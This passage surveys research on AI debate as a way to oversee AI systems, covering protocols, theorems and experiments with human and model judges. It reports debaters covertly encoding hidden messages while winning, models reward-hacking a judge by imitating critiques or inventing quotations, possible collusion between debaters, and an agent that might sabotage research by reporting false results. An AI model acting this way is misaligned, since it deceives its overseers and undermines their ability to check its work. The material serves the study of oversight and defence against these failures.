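An example from OpenAI about choosing a vacation relies on the same assumption. If Alice proposes Alaska, Bob can beat her by naming somewhere the judge would like better, so her only safe proposal is the judge's favorite destination. This works if the debaters know the judge's tastes. If neither knows that the judge hates humid weather, the judge gets whichever of their two guesses is better.

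In a variant of this example, an archive of 1,048,576 photographs replaces the ledger. An entry is 1 if the owner would keep the photograph and 0 if she would throw it away. The question is how many she would keep, and she is the judge. She can decide about any one photograph at a glance, but nothing the debaters have seen helps them predict her choices, so to them each photograph has a 50% chance of being kept. Knowledge now overlaps, since the debaters know what is in the archive and the owner knows what she likes.

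An honest Alice can't complete even the first round. To give a sub-total for half the archive, she would need to know 524,288 decisions that the owner hasn't made. Her best estimate of the total is half the archive, which has about a 1 in 1,300 chance of being exactly right.

Honesty also stops giving Alice an advantage. Whatever total she states, the dispute ends at a single photograph, and her claim about it is right half the time. If Bob knows no more than she does, she wins as often by saying that the owner would keep every photograph as by giving her best estimate.

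Partial knowledge of the owner's choices restores some of the advantage. If both debaters can predict the same 95% of her choices, Alice's sub-totals contain about 52,000 wrong predictions, but Bob can't tell where they are, so a photograph he picks is one of them only 5% of the time. The owner could also decide on 1,000 photographs chosen at random, which would usually estimate the share she keeps to within about 3 percentage points. This survey would take 1,000 human judgments, whereas the ledger took one look-up.

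### Debaters with limited computing power

Under the 2018 theorem, the honest side may need vastly more computing power than a liar. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side needs only a moderate amount, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob names one faulty step, and the judge checks that step. If people always give the same answer to the same question, the judge needs a fixed number of human judgments, however long the argument is.

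People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues add a version of debate for questions that people answer differently. In their example, an AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and must exclude studies with clear flaws. Alice says there is a 3/4 chance that a rater would call a certain study flawed. The debaters jointly draw a random number to decide whether the study counts as flawed, so neither can steer the result. If Bob disputes the 3/4, the question goes to a group of raters, and Alice wins if close to 3/4 of them call the study flawed. She therefore has to know what share of raters hold each view, not only which view is more common.

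This version needs a stability condition: if every rater probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most Kδ, for some constant K. The judge then accepts a true claim at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40% of the time, and repeating the debate widens the gap. The number of human judgments grows with K², not with the length of the argument. But with the constants in the written protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million judgments to settle one dispute, so the theorem describes how the number of judgments grows but doesn't give a practical estimate of how many to plan for.

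Writing out the whole argument also takes a lot of effort. For a large piece of software, Alice would have to explain why every part of the code works. Recursive debate, as in the ledger example, examines only the disputed part, but it has a weakness that Beth Barnes described in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into pieces so hard that nobody can find the false one.

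Suppose Alice falsely claims that a 600-digit number is prime. Bob can quickly show that it isn't, because fast tests exist, but the tests don't reveal its factors. Alice splits her claim into a thousand smaller ones, each that the number has no factor in a particular range. Bob knows that at least one of these is false but can't tell which, so he will probably pick a true one to challenge and lose. Both debaters have the same information, but Bob lacks the ability to find the error.

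*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) shifts the burden of finding a flaw to Alice. Bob gives a probability for each of her sub-claims. Alice must pick one and say whether his figure is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If neither can find a mistake by the other, Bob wins. In the prime example, he could give every sub-claim a probability of 99.9%. Those figures are consistent with one sub-claim in a thousand being false, and Alice can't show that any figure is wrong.

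An honest Bob wins on average against a false claim, using computing power comparable to Alice's. An honest Alice wins if she can find a stable way to split the question into parts she can solve. A split is stable if small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't greatly affect the truth of the whole. The argument about primes isn't stable, because lowering a thousand probabilities by a tenth of a percentage point each is enough to make the main claim false. Alice would therefore lose with that argument even if the number were prime, and would have to find another. The judge only has to settle the narrow claim left at the end.

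The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision of the paper uses the separate probability of each sub-claim instead. The guarantee still has two limits. It holds on average across questions, so the judge can still accept individual false claims, and Bob's winning strategy depends on the strategy Alice has already chosen.

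In October 2026 the same three researchers, with Jonah Brown-Cohen, removed both limits in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Suppose Alice's conclusion holds if most of 99 published papers support it, and she says that 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 must not support it. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a 1 in 4 chance of catching a false claim. If Alice instead says that 50 papers support her, a single error overturns the conclusion and his chance drops to 1 in 50. The protocol lets Bob object that such an argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses.

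Each sub-claim i has a weight tᵢ ≥ 0, and every set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The measure of sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest possible sum of all the weights under this constraint. Bob uses the weights that achieve this minimum and picks sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ, which gives him at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. If the argument has d levels, he catches a lie with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ.

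With ρ = 4 and five levels, one debate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie, so about 3,000 debates, each ending in one human judgment, give a 95% chance. Checking the full tree of sub-claims, with 99 at every branch, would take about 9.5 billion human judgments. Doubly-efficient debate could reduce that to one, but the debaters would have to work through the whole tree. Honesty is now each side's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other side does.

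In this protocol, Bob needs to know how Alice's conclusion depends on her sub-claims, but he doesn't need to know anything about the judge. Alice still has to answer every sub-claim as the judge would. If an honest Alice mispredicts the judge on 1% of final claims, she loses about 30 of the 3,000 debates, while a liar who knows the judge perfectly may lose only about three.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that any protocol treating human judgment as a black box needs on the order of ρᵈ human judgments, so no such protocol can do fundamentally better. Further progress would require some knowledge of how people reach their judgments, beyond the answers they give.

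### Debaters who must learn the judge

All these protocols assume that the honest debater can already predict the judge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, from November 2026, drops that assumption. The debaters know only a set of possible judges that includes the real one. In each round they receive a question, propose an answer, argue about it and hear the verdict. Nobody tells them the correct answer, and the aim is to propose as few wrong answers as possible.

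A debater can then keep winning while being wrong. In one constructed example, a yes-or-no question comes up repeatedly, and Alice has two arguments. The first leads the judge to the correct answer whatever Bob says, and the second leads the judge to adopt Bob's answer. With probability 1/4, Alice opens with the wrong answer and the second argument. If Bob agrees with her, she wins, so she has no reason to change and stays wrong forever.

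Whether Bob agrees depends on his objective. If he only tries to limit his worst-case losses, he has no reason to oppose Alice, because an Alice who knows the judge could beat him every time. If he tries to minimize the losses he could have avoided, he always opposes her, and she loses only 1.5 rounds on average before finding the right answer and the argument that gets the judge to accept it.

Even this objective isn't always enough. In another example, opposing debaters can be wrong on half the questions, while debaters who cooperate to work out the judge's views make at most one mistake. Competitive debate may therefore be the wrong way to learn what a person wants.

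A judge's mistakes also do more damage in debate than wrong labels do in ordinary training. When a learner sees correct labels, a few wrong ones add roughly the same number of mistakes. In debate, if cooperating debaters would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can lead to on the order of kd mistakes. With d = 10, five wrong verdicts could lead to about 50 wrong answers.

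In the photo archive example, the debaters may have to learn the owner's choices from her verdicts as judge. Each yes-or-no verdict gives them at most one bit, so if her choices follow no pattern, they need about a million verdicts to learn them all. They need far fewer if her choices follow a few rules, such as keeping any picture with her children in it.

### When the judge sees only a few facts

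*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that an AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computing power than from facts it has learned. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study this kind of knowledge gap in a model they call feature debate. The world is a long list of facts, or features, and both debaters see all of them. At the start, the judge knows only how likely each possible world is. In each of N rounds, each debater reveals one feature, and neither lies because the judge could check. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

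In a debate of N rounds, the correct answer wins if it depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal them all without help. With just one more relevant feature, the winning answer can be as wrong as possible. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all 11 of its cables are sound, and the debate lasts 10 rounds. The honest debater can show that 10 cables are sound, but if the dishonest debater only describes the paint, the judge never learns about the eleventh.

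Debate is harder when the answer depends on whether the number of positive features is odd or even. These features are complements, like the two database versions in the software patch example. The judge stays at 50% until the debaters have revealed the last feature, so if there are more than N, the best answer for both debaters is 50%, even though both know the truth. A debater can also waste the other's time by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution, because the other must then use a round to reveal the solution.

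Debate does better when each fact is independent evidence about the answer. Each fact then multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, and both sides present their strongest evidence first. Suppose four facts favor "yes" and multiply its odds by 8, 4, 4 and 4, while two facts favor "no" and divide those odds by 16 and 2. If the judge starts at even odds, all the evidence together gives 16 to 1 for "yes", or 94%. After two rounds, each side has shown evidence worth a factor of 32, so the judge is still at 50%. The error comes from evidence the debaters had no time to present, and it shrinks as the debate gets longer.

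Kovařík and Carey also give a warning sign that designers can measure. If the outcome depends heavily on who speaks last, it is probably far from the truth. In their model, the worst-case error is at least half the gap between the judge's final estimates under the two speaking orders.

Their proofs cover only debaters who see everything, so the judge's knowledge is again nested within the debaters' knowledge. They mention a possible extension to debaters with an incomplete view, which they say matters most for questions about human preferences, such as which restaurant to visit.

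### Winning honestly while pursuing another aim

In September 2026, Holland and colleagues measured how far a debater in doubly-efficient debate can pursue another aim while winning honestly. In their example, Alice debates whether a bridge is unsafe. She can prove that it is while choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, which nobody asked her to assess.

In the formal version, Alice must report a probability at each step of her argument. She raises each report by a small amount Δ if the hidden message is "yes" and lowers it by Δ if the message is "no". Bob and the judge allow small discrepancies because their estimates come from samples. If Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is about 150 times the stability constant K, the shifts barely change her chance of winning.

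The information in the transcript about the hidden message grows with Δ² times the number of steps, until it covers a substantial part of the message. With K = 1, the largest safe shift is about 0.04 percentage points. A shift of that size produces a substantial signal only after several million steps, so signaling this way is a threat mainly in very long computations. A debater who can choose between whole arguments might need far less time, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

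Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge a persistent drift as well as a single bad report. Averaging over the last W steps makes shifts of about 1/(d√W) detectable. With this check, Alice still wins a true case at least 60% of the time if she reports honestly, but less than 1% of the time if she keeps shifting her reports by that much. The judge must do more work, and the check stops only this way of sending a message.

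### Human error and the safety case

Most of these guarantees assume that the judge's answers are correct. In the oracle models they are correct by definition, because the right answer is whatever follows from people's judgments. If most raters wrongly think that a flawed study is sound, the model counts "sound" as correct. The caffeine protocol can handle disagreement among raters, but not a mistake that most of them share. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong about some questions.

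OpenAI raised a similar worry in 2018. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so an honest debater may have to rely on premises that both debaters accept and the judge rejects. Possible remedies include taking a majority vote among several judges, giving more weight to better judges, and identifying the kinds of questions people can't judge reliably.

These errors matter for *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. As Holland and colleagues note, the argument from success in debate to honesty needs extra assumptions about training and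 deployment. The safety case makes four claims:

- Training has made the agent good at debate.
- An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
- The agent doesn't become much less honest once it is in use.
- The setting can tolerate some errors.

Human error is the main threat to the inference that a skilled agent is honest. Training rewards the agent for persuading the judges it has, so skill implies honesty only if their mistakes are too rare or too random to exploit. A setting that tolerates some error can handle an occasional false result, but not a mistake that judges make every time.

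The same step also depends on the agent knowing enough about the judges. An honest agent that can't predict their answers will lose some debates for that reason alone, and training will then penalize it for honest answers.

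## Does debate help judges who know less?

The theorems describe debaters who play perfectly and a judge whose answers define the truth. Experimenters have to use real debaters and judges, and they choose questions whose answers they already know so that they can tell when a judge is wrong. To put the judge at a disadvantage, some experimenters hide evidence from the judge, and others show the judge everything but pick a person or model who reasons less well than the debaters.

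Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. Usually the experimenters assign the adviser the wrong answer half of the time. A judge who always believed the adviser would be right half of the time, so outperforming consultancy is weaker evidence that debate helps than outperforming a judge who answers alone.

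### Judges who can't see the evidence

OpenAI ran the first experiment in 2018, using pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that had learned to recognize digits from six random non-black pixels. Two programs saw the whole picture and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, three each. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The honest side won 88.9% of the time, while the classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels instead.

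That figure depends on a rule that both sides name their digit before they start. Without the rule, a liar could settle on whichever wrong digit the pixels came to suggest, and the honest side won only 74.4% of the time. Most successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. OpenAI suspected that the ban on showing black pixels was to blame, since an honest debater who knew the digit wasn't an 8 couldn't prove it by showing a black patch where an 8 would be white.

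Later experimenters replaced the picture with a long passage of text, using QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice reading questions. In the first of these studies, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a passage wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments didn't help people who hadn't read the whole passage. The team then added a round of counter-arguments, and *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) reports that people did about as well without any arguments as with them.

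The first positive result came from longer debates between people. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people recruited at New York University, 12 of them undergraduates on the debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters could read a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters. The judge saw only a question, two possible answers, and what the debaters wrote or quoted. Judges could question the debaters and chose when to stop, losing a few points for each extra round.

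Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The researchers estimated that judges could reach at most about 92.5% accuracy, because some questions were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key. On average, a debate revealed only 3.5% of the story. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the team added consultancy several months after the debates began and the participants changed over that time.

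In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has also read the story and can quote it. Still, in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed evidence that would have helped. The researchers also tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model, as the debater. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, so the second debater made no detectable difference. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as people did. It was also bad at defending wrong answers, which made its consultancies easier to judge.

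A few months later, a better model and more careful selection of its arguments changed the result. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. Human judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, compared with 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. Language models acting as judges were right 48%, 54% and 76% of the time under the same three conditions.

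Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were. Debaters were more persuasive when defending the right answer, and this advantage grew with their skill, so judges became more accurate as the debaters improved. Judges became less accurate as consultants improved, because skill helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones. These results support OpenAI's claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when both sides can quote a text that contains the refutation.

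Training models to debate produces a similar pattern. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), models learned to debate by playing against themselves, and judges became more accurate as the models became better debaters. In one test, each side wrote a single speech without seeing the other's, and judges still did better with models trained to debate than with two models trained as consultants and assigned to opposite sides. Because the format was the same, the difference must have come from what each kind of training had rewarded.

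All of these experiments are designed so that the judge's knowledge is nested in the debaters'. The debaters see the whole picture or passage, which contains everything that bears on the answer. The judge sees only the question and the parts of the evidence that the debaters choose to reveal. Michael and colleagues used fiction so that judges couldn't draw on anything they already knew. Few real overseers start out knowing as little as these judges, who gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% before 91% of the debates.

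The judge also needs some way to check claims about evidence they can't see. As OpenAI pointed out in 2018, nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. Verified quotations solve this problem in the story experiments. Software marks a quotation as genuine if it matches the story word for word, and Khan and colleagues told judges to trust only marked quotations. This gives the judge a little direct access to the hidden text, much like the single look-up that settles the ledger dispute.

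Verifying a quotation confirms that the words appear in the text, but not what they mean in context. For example, a captain in a story might say that the ship is safe and admit two pages later to having lied. A judge who sees only the first quotation will be misled, even though it is genuine. The judge depends on the other debater to find and quote the admission, which works when both debaters have read the same text.

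### Judges who see everything but reason less well

Kenton and colleagues criticized this design in 2024 for artificially limiting the judge. AI systems that surpass people will probably be better at mathematics, logic and creativity, as well as having read more.

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks, with 128 questions in each. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was used for the debaters, and the judge was either the same model or one of three weaker ones. Debate helped on the three tasks where an article was hidden from the judge, but it did not beat letting the judge read the article. On the other tasks, five with text alone and one with images, debate gave a somewhat weaker judge little or no advantage. Kenton and colleagues suggest that language models may be poor judges partly because they are mostly trained to answer questions directly.

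Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. The researchers call consultancy a weak baseline, so they also tried a version in which the adviser chose which answer to defend. A lone adviser convinced judges as easily when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. When a second model argued against the adviser, judges accepted right answers slightly less often and wrong answers much less often. This matters for training because a judge who accepts everything would reinforce the system's existing mistakes.

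If the judge can already see all the evidence, a second debater can help only by contributing something else. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated when a second debater does this. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, which was a copy of the same model, agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave its reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was a consultancy in which the first model defended its own solution, so no model had to argue for an answer it considered wrong.

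The study covered 976 programming problems, 120 puzzles and five pairs of models. It scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a shorter account of the same work by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, also reports how often the judge had checked the solution for itself when it reached a correct verdict.

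| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score from consultancy to debate | How often the judge checked: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
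| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the last two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked less often when there was a critic.

One programming problem shows how debate can work. It asked for a tree, a branching diagram of n points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total. The proposed program rejected only totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. On its own, the judge found nothing wrong in the sample cases and approved the program. The critic then pointed out that a total of 3 is impossible with three points, because the minimum is 5. The judge was able to confirm this flaw, which it hadn't found alone, and rejected the program.

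In another case, the judge rejected a correct objection. The critic noted that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrote out a table of checks that included a special rule for zero that wasn't in the program, and confidently dismissed the objection.

In the three pairs where debate helped, it reduced the rate at which judges approved incorrect solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how often they rejected correct ones. Argument after the critic's first message added almost nothing. When the researchers removed it, the judge reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. They conclude that a single independent critique may work as well as a full debate and take less compute.

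Five pairs are too few to settle why debate helped some judges and not others. Neither condition held in the last two pairs, so either could be responsible. A critic who is only as accurate as the judge could still help if the two make different mistakes, but the judges in those pairs rarely checked enough to test this. The size of the gain also depends on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pair's gain fell from 14 points to 7.3.

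### Training against a judge

Of the studies so far, only the self-play study trained AI debaters to win. Training gives a model thousands of chances to discover what its judge overlooks. Learning to exploit those oversights instead of doing the task well is called reward hacking, as when an agent gets a high score for a plagiarized story.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic would help a judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's judgments supply the rewards for training another. The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as the judge. Depending on the version, the judge read either the solution alone or the solution and a critique written by the model being trained. The critique earned whatever reward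 the solution lost. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, not for training.

Without a critic, the model's scores kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments into its solutions that imitated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, it was doing this about 90% of the time. The judge's reviews shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

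Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The researchers think it matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic. On a task with no answer key, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had begun to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critic learned to exploit the judge as well. In early runs it won almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think debate training probably leads players to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them. The word limits also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

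In another test, they weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The critic then routinely invented quotations from the solution, which easily swayed the judge even though it could see the real solution. Letting the first side reply raised accuracy almost to that of the standard judge with one critique. Replies may have helped here, but not in the tests by Elasky and colleagues, because these critics had learned to bluff. A tool that verified quotations would probably have helped too.

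These results are from mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, so they don't show that debate training works for research plans or policy advice. In October 2026, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that there was no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production. Companies may use methods they haven't documented, though.

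### Judges who already have an opinion

On many real questions, judges start with a view, whereas the people who judged the science fiction debates had no reason to care which answer was right. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge 121 factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptical. Each judge answered before and after three rounds with one or two AI advisers that had access to relevant sources.

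Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points for both mainstream and skeptical judges. The figures in the study's summary, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for skeptical ones, are the gaps between final accuracy with debate and final accuracy with consultancy. The 15.2-point gap is wide mainly because consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. The 4.7-point gap is small enough to be due to chance.

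The consultancy results suggest why. When mainstream judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 39.5% still had the right answer at the end. When the judges started with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, 77.5% switched to the right answer. So these judges were open to persuasion but had trouble telling a good case from a bad one when they heard only one side. Mainstream judges abandoned a right answer in 8.6% of all their debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of all their consultancy sessions.

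*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, with 507 people and topics that few of them would know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Each person judged only one case. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Among those who spoke to a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change too small to be meaningful. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

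In the theory, an honest debater who can't predict the judge may lose for that reason alone. These debaters didn't know what the judge believed, yet they moved people toward the truth. They could do this because the correct answer didn't depend on the judges' beliefs. For example, they needed to know that supersonic passenger aircraft had flown, but not whether the judge had heard of them.

Language models did less well as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be due to chance, and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also instructed some models to adopt a false general belief. With that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. Some other models improved under the same instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro the most.

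Carro and colleagues propose that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks and less when it has to overturn a belief. Most of the relevant facts were probably in their models' training data, so the models had little to learn from the debaters, whereas Khan's models couldn't know what was in the story. Another possibility is that debate works best when the judge is somewhat less capable than the debaters but not too far behind, though the researchers call this tentative and didn't vary the gap directly. The results on false beliefs are harder to interpret, because a model told to play someone who holds a belief may keep defending it because it is following instructions, not because the debate failed to persuade it.

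Groups of judges can partly correct for individual mistakes. When the researchers combined people's verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further. Among copies of a single language model, discussion mostly moved the minority toward the majority, and judges with the right answer gave it up more often than judges with the wrong answer corrected theirs.

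### Judges who can check a few facts

In a small experiment described in an online post, letting a judge look things up did not make it harder to fool. The experimenter used an AI model to write page-long descriptions of three imaginary continents and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, read the descriptions and debated each question three times. The judge couldn't read the descriptions but could ask a few yes-or-no questions of another model that had read them.

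| Questions the judge could ask | Lies that fooled the larger judge (70B) | Lies that fooled the smaller judge (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for 20 questions, which comes from 39. A little checking made both judges worse, and only extensive checking made the larger one better.

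Two kinds of mistake explain most of the damage. The larger judge tended to ask about the honest debater's true statements in words that went slightly beyond the text. For example, it asked whether the text said that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention a dispute, so the fact-checking model should have answered that the text didn't address the point. Instead it answered no, and the judge stopped trusting the honest debater. The smaller judge more often asked about the dishonest debater's true but irrelevant statements. When the fact-checking model answered yes, the judge trusted the rest of that debater's case.

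The first mistake comes largely from a fault in the fact-checker, and a better fact-checker might prevent it. Even a perfect fact-checker would not prevent the second, because the judge chose the wrong thing to check. A judge with only two questions has to guess which facts matter without having read the description. Verified quotations partly avoid this problem because the debaters, who know the whole text, decide what the judge should see.

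### Debaters who may change their minds

In standard debate, the two sides are not allowed to agree. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. In their method, two models that gave different answers look for the crux, the specific claim or step on which they differ. After each exchange, either model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model gives the final verdict.

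The researchers tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Averaged across all the tests, the judge was right 19.6% of the time alone, 49.2% with standard debate and 62.1% with disagreement resolution. Standard debate therefore did no better than picking one of the two models' answers at random, which would be right half the time.

Two other comparisons make the new method look less impressive. The judge reached 57.0% just by reading arguments that the two models wrote without seeing each other's work. The stronger model in each pair was right 64.6% of the time by itself, so an overseer who knew which model was stronger could have done slightly better than the new method by accepting that model's answer. But an overseer might not know which model is stronger, especially if it varies by subject.

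The judge also had very little to do. The two models reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases in the tests for which Jiang and colleagues report this figure. The experiment therefore measures how well two models settle a disagreement between themselves, and provides little evidence about whether a weak judge can supervise them. The final verdict was still wrong more than a third of the time, mostly because the models had agreed on the wrong answer. With stronger judges, standard debate did slightly better than the new method.

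The researchers assume that both models are trying to find the truth. They say dishonest models would undermine either method, but the two methods may not be equally vulnerable. Two models that wanted to mislead the judge could agree with each other, and this judge would almost always have accepted their answer. Standard debate at least gives one side a reason to object.

### Facts that only the judge has

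None of these experiments gave the judge relevant facts that the debaters couldn't see. When the story was hidden from them, judges knew less than the debaters, and the judges of code and mathematics saw the same material as the debaters. Some judges already had opinions about COVID-19, but the debaters had the sources that settled the question. The judge who could check facts checked them against a text that both debaters had read. Debate with overlapping knowledge is therefore close to untested, although knowledge overlaps in this way whenever a manager asks for advice on a client whom only the manager has met.

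Michael and colleagues come closest to the problem when they discuss ambiguous questions. In their experiment, the correct reading of an ambiguous question was the one its author had intended, and everyone tried to guess it. When a real user asks an ambiguous question, the answer depends on the user's situation, values and reasons for asking. The debaters would have to know these things already, infer them, or ask. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters might need to gather information from the judge before committing to an answer.

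The software patch would make a simple test. Two debaters read the code and know which database version it needs, while the judge knows which version the client runs. If the judge says nothing, neither debater can do better than 50% at predicting whether the patch will break the client's system, and an honest debater has no advantage over a liar. They can still help the judge reach the correct answer by debating which version the patch needs, because the judge can compare it with the client's version. An experimenter could measure how often debaters turn to that question unprompted, and how often the judge volunteers the client's version.

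Michael and colleagues warn that asking the judge is also risky, because debaters could use the conversation to talk the judge into a reading of the question that leads to an answer against the judge's interests. An accuracy score wouldn't reveal this if it were calculated by treating the judge's final reading as correct.

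## Can honest reports be combined without knowing who knows what?

Much of debate's design is meant to catch liars. But even if every adviser is honest and reasons perfectly, an overseer who hears only their conclusions can go wrong, because the right way to combine two reports depends on how the advisers' knowledge is related.

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a test that is ten times as likely to come up positive for people who have it. After one positive result, the chance of disease is about 1%. Suppose two doctors each tell a patient "1%". If both read the same test result, the chance is still about 1%. If each ran a separate test, and false positives on the two tests are unrelated, the chance is about 9%. The patient can't tell from the two reports alone which of these is correct.

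### What a listener can guarantee

Arieli and colleagues study a listener in the patient's position, whom they call the aggregator. Two experts start from the same prior, the probability they give an event before seeing any evidence. Each then sees a private signal and honestly reports an updated probability, x₁ or x₂. The aggregator must combine the two reports into a single forecast, f(x₁, x₂), without knowing the prior or the information structure. The three meet only once, so the aggregator has no track record to consult.

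A forecast f has a squared error of (1 − f)² if the event happens and f² if it doesn't. Let x* be the forecast of the fully informed observer against whom regret is measured. On average, the aggregator's extra squared error equals the squared distance between the two forecasts. The regret of a rule f is the worst value this can take:

R(f) = max E[(f(x₁, x₂) − x*)²],

where the maximum covers every information structure that the aggregator can't rule out.

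If the aggregator can't rule anything out, always saying 50% keeps regret to at most 0.25, because 50% is never more than 0.5 away from x*. No rule has a better worst-case guarantee, because in the two-bit example both experts always say 50% while x* is always 0 or 1. An aggregator who has to allow for complements therefore gets no better guarantee from listening to the experts than from ignoring them, though listening may help a great deal in ordinary cases.

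### When one expert knows everything the other knows

If the aggregator knows that one expert's knowledge contains the other's, the lowest achievable regret falls to about 0.0225, which corresponds to a typical distance of 15 percentage points from the best forecast. Some regret remains because the aggregator doesn't know which expert knows more.

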